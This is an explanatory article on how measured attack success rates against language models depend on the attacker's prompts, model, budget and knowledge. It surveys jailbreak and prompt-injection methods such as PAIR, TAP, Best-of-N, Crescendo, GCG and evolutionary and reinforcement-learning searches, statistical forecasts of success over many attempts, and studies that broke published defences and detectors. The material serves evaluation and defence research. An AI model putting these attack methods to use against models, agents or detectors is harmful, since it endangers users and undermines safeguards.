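# How much measured AI model vulnerability depends on the attacker's prompts, model and budget

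## What a red-team result measures

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. Most published work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Red teams commonly summarize their results as an attack success rate, which depends heavily on who is attacking. Meta SecAlign, for example, is a language model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. Its developers measured a rate of 2% using a fixed set of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 96% using a search that revised its prompts based on the model's responses.

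### Terms

Every red-team test has a target, an attacker and a judge. The target is the model or system under attack, including any filters around it, so adding a filter to a model makes it a different target. The attacker is the person, program or AI model that writes the attacking prompts. The judge decides from the target's response whether the attack succeeded. It may be a human reader, a rule that searches the response for refusal phrases, or another language model with written scoring instructions.

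A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get help that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, an outsider makes the model act against its user by planting instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to separate instructions from data. A user who asks an assistant to summarise an inbox therefore has no guarantee that it will summarise the instructions in an email rather than follow them.

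The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under a stated procedure. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a forbidden question or a payment from the victim's bank account. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas researchers report a share of goals and differ in how many attacks they allow for each. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the rate over individual test cases. If a red team sends five prompts for each of 100 goals and gets 20 harmful responses, spread over 12 goals, it could correctly report either 4% (of prompts) or 12% (of goals).

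Adding the number of attempts to the name removes some of this ambiguity. ASR@k is the share of goals achieved at least once within k attempts. For n goals,

ASR@k = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sᵢ is 1 if at least one of the first k responses for goal i satisfies the judge, and 0 otherwise. More attempts give more chances to succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a simple case: if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, although no single attempt has become any more effective.

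The attack budget is how many target calls or how much computation, money or human time the attacker may use. A target call is one response that the target generates during an attack. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses target calls as its main measure of budget for attackers who can only send prompts and read replies. All such attackers must make target calls, and providers limit these calls and may suspend accounts that send many hostile prompts. Anyone running the attack can also count target calls, even when the target is a closed commercial model whose computation can't be observed from outside. *Fair ASR* counts calls to the attacking model separately, because some attacks use fewer target calls by writing and revising many prompts before sending one.

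A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Chouldechova and colleagues define it more formally as a criterion for success, a distribution of goals from which the test requests are drawn, and the conditions of the attack, including its resources and information. An attack success rate (ASR) is a statistical estimate of how often attacks succeed under that threat model.

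### One attack, step by step

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is an early automated jailbreak in which one language model attacks another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe it as a loop of four steps:

1. The attacking model, which has instructions about the goal and about ways of persuading, proposes a prompt.
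2. The target receives the prompt and responds.
3. The judge scores the prompt and the response together.
4. If the attack has failed, the prompt, the response and the score go back to the attacking model, which writes a revised prompt.

The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the allowed rounds run out. The attacking model keeps the whole history of the exchange, while the target receives only the newest prompt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 loops in parallel for up to three rounds each, so PAIR could call the target at most 90 times per goal.

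Nasr and colleagues find that most successful attacks that adjust to their target share four steps, which they call propose, score, select and update. These steps describe attacks by people as well as by programs. In a contest they organised, participants typed an injection into a text box, watched what the AI agent did with it, learned from an automatic check whether they had succeeded, and then edited their best attempts.

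A static attack uses a fixed set of prompts written without reference to the target or defence under test. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the defence's design or the target's responses. An attack can also be partly adaptive. For example, someone who runs PAIR unaltered against a new defence adapts to the target's responses but not to the defence's design. Nasr and colleagues consider this too weak a test, particularly on a small budget.

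### What makes an attacker strong

Attacker strength has four parts, and a change in any of them can change the ASR while the target stays the same.

The first factor is the attacker's prompts and strategies, which include persuasive techniques, the instructions to an attacking model and the procedure for choosing what to try next. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for PAIR's attacking model, based on logical appeal, appeal to authority and role-play, and found that these could lead to very different jailbreaks.

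The same instructions may also work better when a more capable model or person carries them out. To compare attack methods fairly, He and colleagues gave every method that relies on an attacking model the same one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and repeated the tests with another of similar size. Both models are small, so the results don't show what the same methods would achieve with a leading model as the attacker. Nasr and colleagues observe that open contests for human attackers draw everyone from experts to beginners, so the average entrant's results may understate what people can do.

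Budgets differ by orders of magnitude between published attacks. PAIR makes at most 90 calls to the target model per goal, while Chao and colleagues allowed about 256,000 for GCG, a rival method that searches for effective strings of text. Attacks can also succeed often on a small budget. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reached a 50% ASR on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request, for $9.

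The remaining part is knowledge and feedback. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With full access to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, an attacker can inspect the model's internal states and calculate how a change to the prompt would alter its output.
- With access to output scores, the attacker sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and can tell when a failed prompt has come closer to working.
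- With text only, the attacker sees the finished response and nothing else.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from its access to the model. Evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a convention in security research that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues follow this convention and recommend that companies give their human red teams the details of every defence. But this knowledge helps only attacks that can exploit it. Debenedetti and colleagues tried mostly generic injections in 2024, and information about the system or the victim helped these attacks little.

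### Attack families and test sets

Researchers have developed several families of attack, which draw on these four parts in different proportions.

- Hand-written templates wrap every request in the same prepared text, such as a fictional scene, a cipher or a piece of computer code. They need no attacking model, and the attempts run out when the templates do.
- Best-of-N, the method of Hughes and colleagues, relies on repeated random variation. A program scrambles letters or changes capitals at random and resends the request until some version gets a harmful answer. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, one plain request succeeded for 0.6% of goals and up to 10,000 variations for 78%.
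- PAIR belongs to a family in which a language model leads the search. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended it into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), where the attacking model writes several revisions at each step and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they cost a target call. With only one revision per step, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was 48% instead of 84%.
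- Crescendo, from Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, spreads the attack over a conversation. It opens with a harmless question and escalates gradually, referring back to the target's own replies. People can do this by hand, and the three researchers also built a tool that automates it.
- The search that defeated Meta SecAlign is evolutionary. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts, and a language model rewrites a sample of them using the scores and responses they have received.
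- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's weights to find a string of characters that, when it follows a request, makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that strings developed on open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights they did not have. An attacker can thus make up for missing access to one model with full access to another.
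- Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. Prompts that score well earn a reward, and the training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more like them. In one case Nasr and colleagues saw such an attacker start with crude prompts that failed at once and end with a precise attack on the mechanism of the defence.
- Human experts work by judgement and trial and error, and Nasr and colleagues report that they still routinely outperform automated attacks.

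Many studies take their attack goals from one of two public test sets. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues built for jailbreaks, contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 use only text and 110 involve images. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests prompt injection against agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email and banking software. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 such pairs. AgentDojo uses fixed rules to check outcomes, such as whether money has been transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred these rules to an AI judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

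A shared test set fixes the attacker's goals but not how the attacker pursues them. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating AgentDojo as a static benchmark and designed it so that others could add adaptive attacks. Two teams can both report an attack success rate "on AgentDojo" even if one used the ready-made injections and the other called the target model hundreds of times per case.

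### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Some red teaming aims only to discover failures. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof". One harmful response shows that the target can produce one, no matter who obtained it or how. A strong attacker will find more failures and find them sooner, but a novice's success with a single prompt is just as conclusive. The response must be a real failure, so Hughes and colleagues read every output that their automatic judge flagged.

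Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single success doesn't show how consistently an attack works or how much effort it takes. When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had already succeeded once again, they got a harmful response only about 20% of the time.

A red team that finds nothing has learned only that its own attacks failed, and a better attack may still exist. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust; an evaluator can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. That failure is stronger evidence of robustness when the evaluator tried harder, so a description of the attacker matters more in a report of zero successes than in a report of one.

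Other red teaming aims to estimate a rate, usually to support a claim that one model is safer than another or that a new defence has helped. This rate depends on the attacker's strength as well as on the model. Meta SecAlign's attack success rate was 2% against certain fixed prompts and 96% against a persistent search, and each figure is a fair description of how the model fared against that attack.

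Researchers disagree about which attacker a red-team result should represent. Nasr and colleagues assume one with ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much trouble it causes attackers. They don't consider a defence secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary processors. In contrast, He and colleagues object to treating calls to the target model as unlimited, since real providers limit and monitor them. The choice of attacker depends on the decision the result will inform. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent make payments has to consider the one attacker who is determined enough to keep searching. A chatbot provider that wants to know how much casual misuse its filters will stop needs the attack success rate at budgets that casual users have.

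## What statistical theory says about comparing success rates

Suppose one company reports an ASR of 40% for its chatbot and another reports 65%. Whether these figures show that the first chatbot is safer depends on the threat model behind each one. An ASR estimates an underlying probability, which statisticians call the estimand, and that probability changes if the success criterion, the distribution of goals or the attack conditions change.

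Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two estimands must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must accurately measure its estimand (measurement validity). A judge that makes mistakes or a set of unsuitable requests can make an ASR inaccurate. A precise definition can also be useless. For example, a red team could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

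Chouldechova and colleagues explain conceptual coherence with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard treatment are alive after three years. If the researchers had instead counted survivors after two years on the new treatment and three on the standard one, the comparison would be invalid, because patients on the new treatment would have had a year less in which to die. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but no more comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues think this mistake is unlikely in medicine but find its equivalent common in red teaming, where studies compare success rates measured over different numbers of attempts.

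### The best of 392 responses against a single response

Their main case is a 2023 comparison between GCG and a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and its operator can change the settings that control how it picks. The best-known setting is temperature, and raising it makes the model pick unlikely words more often. Generation Exploitation varies these settings and leaves the harmful request unchanged.

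Huang and colleagues, who invented Generation Exploitation, generated eight responses to each request with each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search for an effective string of text, then generated one response with one fixed combination of settings. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31, and they concluded that their method was more effective.

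The calculation that Nguyen and colleagues made for 90 attempts extends to any number. If each response is independently harmful with probability p, all k of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, this comes to 98%. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 will almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and as a failure for GCG, so the published figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which takes 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search and counts a goal as achieved if any of them works.

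They also checked whether the unusual settings made Llama 2 more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed. They generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests with every combination of settings. On the 13B model, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which was often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. On the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings had some effect there apart from that of repeated attempts.

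The same reasoning led Chouldechova and colleagues to test a much simpler attack, which was to repeat the unaltered request. In 2024, Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but the unaltered request only one. That single attempt succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and reached an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others less than 60%.

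These two figures come from different judges, so the gap of 0.05 means little. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and only an attacker who can change the settings can use it. Even so, most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over the plain request could have come from the extra attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new jailbreak show that it beats this repeated-sampling baseline with the same number of attempts. They consider Best-of-N, which also varies the text at random, an even stronger baseline.

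### Why one attempt predicts so little

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ applies to a single request, and p usually differs between requests. ASR@k is the average of the formula over all requests, so it depends on how p is spread across them as well as on the average p.

Two hypothetical targets, A and B, both have a 1% attack success rate with one attempt per request. On target A, each attempt at any request has an independent 1% chance of success, so after 100 attempts per request the attacker has succeeded on about 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). On target B, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Target A is far more vulnerable to a persistent attacker, but a test with one attempt per request cannot show this difference.

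Real attacks differ in this way too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Best-of-N scrambles text at random, and ADV-LLM is a model trained to write strings that make a target comply. ADV-LLM did better on one attempt, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, Best-of-N had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. ADV-LLM's chances of success were concentrated in requests that it broke easily, while Best-of-N had a modest chance on many more. Any ranking of the two attacks therefore needs to state the number of attempts.

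### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict ASR@1,000 from, say, 100 attempts. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula as p, fails for requests with no observed successes. If p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts will fail. If they do, the method sets p to zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, even though the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

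Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how p is distributed across all requests instead of estimating each p separately. Their method has three steps:

1. Make a small number of attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For a request with a known p, the count follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, so the combined model is called Beta-Binomial.
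3. Calculate ASR@k from the fitted α and β.

A request with no successes now counts as evidence that many values of p are small, without implying that any of them is zero.

The last step has an exact formula. Among requests that have already failed j times, the average chance that the next attempt also fails is (β + j)/(α + β + j). This chance grows with j, because the easy requests drop out and the hard ones remain. Multiplying these chances together gives the share of requests that survive all k attempts, so

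ASR@k = 1 − [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × … × [(β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)].

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.4/4.4, so ASR@1 is about 9%. Among requests where the first attempt fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.4/5.4, or 7.4%. Among those where 100 attempts fail, the next has only a 0.4% chance. The share of requests with at least one success still rises, to 74% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. The table compares this case with two imaginary targets that have the same ASR@1.

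| Chance of success across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% for every request | 9% | 61% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| 100% for 9.1% of requests, zero for the others | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

When k is large, the share of requests that survive is close to C/k^α, where C is a constant that depends on α and β. In the example, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the surviving share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Feng and colleagues forecast best when they start from the ASR measured at the small budget and use only the fitted α to extend it. If 26.4% of requests survive 100 attempts, about 10.5% should survive 1,000.

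They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attackers, two targets and two judges. The third attacker was Jailbreak-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks, and the second target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then predicted it from 100 attempts drawn at random. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was 6.05 points, for scrambling against GPT-4.1-mini, where they predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

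These are good forecasts, but they extend only ten times beyond the data, and the targets were a small open model and an inexpensive commercial one. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests tended to have success rates near 0 or 1. The forecasts were more often too low than too high, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim.

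The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR. Scrambling needed 484 attempts per request to reach 95% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the forecast from 200 attempts was 466. For Jailbreak-R1 on the same target, the forecast was 382 attempts and the true number was 320, so a developer relying on the forecast would have overestimated the attempts needed by about a fifth.

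Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar method on other data in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They fitted a Beta-Binomial model to records of jailbreaks, mathematics problems and programming problems, with 10,000 attempts on each item. They predicted success rates for up to 1,000 attempts from small samples, more accurately than earlier methods on all three kinds of task. They also made more attempts on the items with the lowest success rates so far, because easy items add almost nothing to the forecast.

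The most common earlier method plots success rates against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often led to forecasts above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line may also fit a pattern that holds only for small numbers of attempts. If the true values of p do not follow a beta distribution, the forecast from Kazdan and colleagues' own method will settle on a wrong answer, and more attempts won't correct it.

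### Where the power laws come from

People fit straight lines because Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N results often follow a power law. As the number of attempts k grows, the negative logarithm of the ASR shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k^b, for some constant b. When the ASR is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of requests the attacker has not yet broken.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is puzzling. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100. They checked the records of Hughes and colleagues and found an exponential curve for each request, although the average over requests followed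 a power law on most models.

The hardest requests explain this. After k attempts, most of the unbroken requests are those whose p is less than about 1/k, so the average falls only as fast as the share of such requests shrinks. Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A beta distribution meets this condition with b equal to α, so the Beta-Binomial forecast also approaches a power law as k grows.

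The success rate on Llama 3 8B Instruct rose faster than any power law, an exception that supports this explanation. The attack had broken every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

The exponent thus depends partly on the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear because people design benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty and researchers take more interest in results that form a neat pattern. Feng and colleagues warn that their α and β describe one set of requests with one attacker, target and judge. An exponent measured on HarmBench might not hold for the requests that a real attacker cares about.

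Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a power law. In his model, the average success rates of different requests follow a log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution. The exponent therefore rises with the number of attempts, and each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the last. Biroli used the model to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 10,000 on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of his experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an attacker on a commercial service can't do, but he found the same structure when he scrambled characters instead.

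If Biroli is right, Beta-Binomial forecasts will be too low at very large budgets. The underestimates of Feng and colleagues are consistent with this, though they could have other causes. But some requests may be impossible to break with a given attack, for example because a filter always blocks them. The ASR would then level off below 100%, and the forecasts would be too high. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to allow for this, but a small test can't determine how many such requests there are. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row 99% of the time, so 100 attempts will rarely distinguish it from an impossible one.

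### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Rare failures can add up across different prompts as well as across repeated attempts on a fixed list of requests. A deployed model receives a vast number of different prompts, and a few of them may work far better than any prompt in the evaluation. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how effective the best of these prompts would be.

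Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each prompt, they measured the probability of a particular harmful answer, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, implies that the highest of these probabilities, suitably transformed, should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted this line to the ten most effective prompts in a small sample and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

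They used 900 prompts to forecast the success probability of the most effective prompt among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That margin is wide, but 900 prompts with no visible failure would otherwise give no estimate at all. They also found that an attacker who sends enough prompts can be almost certain to get a harmful answer even when no single prompt works reliably.

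Jones and colleagues then used the forecasts to compare attackers. A red team with a fixed budget could use a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to write many prompts or the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 10 to 100 times fewer. The forecast identified the better option in 63% of 223 cases, while always making the more common choice would have been right in 54%. Where the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The theory can therefore help weigh a better attacking model against a larger budget, but it is much better than guessing only when the difference is large.

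### Attempts that learn, and attacks nobody has tried

All these forecasts assume that attempts don't influence one another. PAIR violates this assumption because it bases each new prompt on earlier failures. The chance of success may rise as the attacking model learns what works, or stay near zero if it keeps refining an approach that won't work, so the formula could overestimate or underestimate success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method, and Biroli excludes PAIR and GCG from his. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt.

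An evaluator can partly solve this problem by treating a complete run of an adaptive attack as one attempt. If every run starts afresh, the runs are independent, and the formulas apply to the number of runs. They don't apply to the number of target calls within a run, or to repeated attempts by a human expert who remembers earlier failures. The target must also stay the same. Once a provider has suspended the attacker's account, for example, further attempts cannot succeed.

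A forecast does not cover strategies that the evaluator has not tried, because the fitted distribution describes how often one attack succeeds. More attempts with it provide information only about that attack. Feng and colleagues ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with the same requests and the same judge. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 75% for ADV-LLM and 99.97% for Jailbreak-R1. Even a perfect forecast from the ADV-LLM data would not have revealed Jailbreak-R1's higher rate.

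## Published defences attacked again by stronger attackers

The developers of a defence may not think of the attacks that work best against it, so another team can test it again with better methods. Researchers have done this with dozens of published defences, and most were weaker than their developers had reported, some far weaker.

### The precedent in image classification

The problem first became clear in programs that label images, which an attacker can make mislabel a picture by slightly changing its pixels. To find these changes, most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the program's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient. These defences stopped attacks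 that followed the gradient, but the pixel changes that fool the program still existed, and attacks built to work around the spoiled gradient could find them.

A model can have this flaw by accident. An image classifier scores every possible label and picks the one with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) studied a published model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack became much more effective.

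Croce and Hein also combined four attacks that need no manual tuning into a test suite called AutoAttack, and ran it on over 50 models from 35 papers. All but one model labelled fewer images correctly under attack than its developers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and they concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

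### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues did the same for language models. They chose twelve recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had near-zero ASRs in their developers' tests. The defences are of four types:

- Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can tell it from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds a string of text optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
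- Training defences change the model's weights. StruQ and Meta SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in data, and Circuit Breakers disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers.
- Detectors are separate models that screen text for attacks. The four in the study were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

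Nasr and colleagues mostly chose their attacks according to the benchmark, and no defence faced all four types of attack. They tested eight defences on AgentDojo against an evolutionary search and human contestants. They used reinforcement learning against the other four (RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel), and also tried the gradient-based method GCG on RPO.

The search covered 80 AgentDojo scenarios and could make up to 800 target calls in each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the injections, and another model scored them from 1 to 10. Against detectors, Gemini also saw the detector's verdict and confidence. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacking model had no safety training and made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per test case. Its instructions included the part of the developers' paper that explains how the defence works. Its reward depended largely on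 the probability the target gave to the words the attacker wanted, which an attacker who sees only the target's text can't observe.

Ready-made injections had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the prompting defences on AgentDojo. The search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both spotlighting and sandwiching on three of the four models tested. Among the training defences, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and reinforcement learning reached 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search got past the detectors Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor in 90% to 94% of scenarios and past a fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, which a detector can't block without also blocking harmless messages. In the attack on Data Sentinel, a model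 was classifying texts by sentiment, and the attacker had to make it label them as spam or non-spam instead. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for two of the models. The static figures come from one of the benchmark's ready-made injections.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
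|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with that injection would have measured an attack success rate of 0% and might have credited the defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model, and PromptGuard didn't lower that figure.

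Some defences did make attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 target calls with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. But with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of its users' ordinary tasks, down from 74%, so part of the protection may come from blocking legitimate material.

In the static column for Gemini 2.5 Pro, PromptGuard and Model Armor let the ready-made injection through in more than a quarter of scenarios. A developer's own near-zero figure might therefore not have held on this model and these tasks even without a stronger attack. The difference between the two columns for the same model is a fairer measure of what the search added than a comparison with the developer's figure.

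### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges had a fixed user task, attacker's goal and model, and only some had a defence. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

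Every challenge was beaten by at least one contestant. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the contestants together succeeded in 100% and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counts as a success for them if anyone succeeded, whereas the search ran only once on each. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

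The share of individual submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. For one pair of tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked against the undefended model and 23.8% worked with PromptGuard in front of it. The people who attacked the defended model were probably more skilled or had more practice, since a filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Nasr and colleagues add that contestants who resubmit repeatedly can also distort the figure.

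### What the new figures can separate

The study shows that the first evaluations understated how vulnerable these defences were. In Nasr and colleagues' own runs against Meta SecAlign, the static injection succeeded in 5% of the 80 scenarios and the search succeeded in 96%, with the same model and tasks.

The study can't show how much each of the attacker's advantages contributed to that increase. Unlike the static injection, the search used a capable model to write its prompts, had up to 800 attempts with feedback after each one and, in some cases, had a description of the defence. Further runs could begin to separate the effects of these advantages, for example by making 800 attempts with variations of the static injection or by withholding feedback from the search.

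The two results for MELON come closest to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the material as containing an injection. A search that used no information about MELON reached a 76% attack success rate on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its injections happened to work only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it soon wrote injections that had a different effect when the agent was summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

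If both searches covered all 80 scenarios, knowledge of MELON let the attacker break about 15 more, leaving only four unbroken. But each figure probably comes from a single search per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues report that results vary a lot from run to run. MELON may also be a special case, since it depends on a secret that is easy to exploit once known. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a similar effect for three defences, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read the defences' code, worked out the hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

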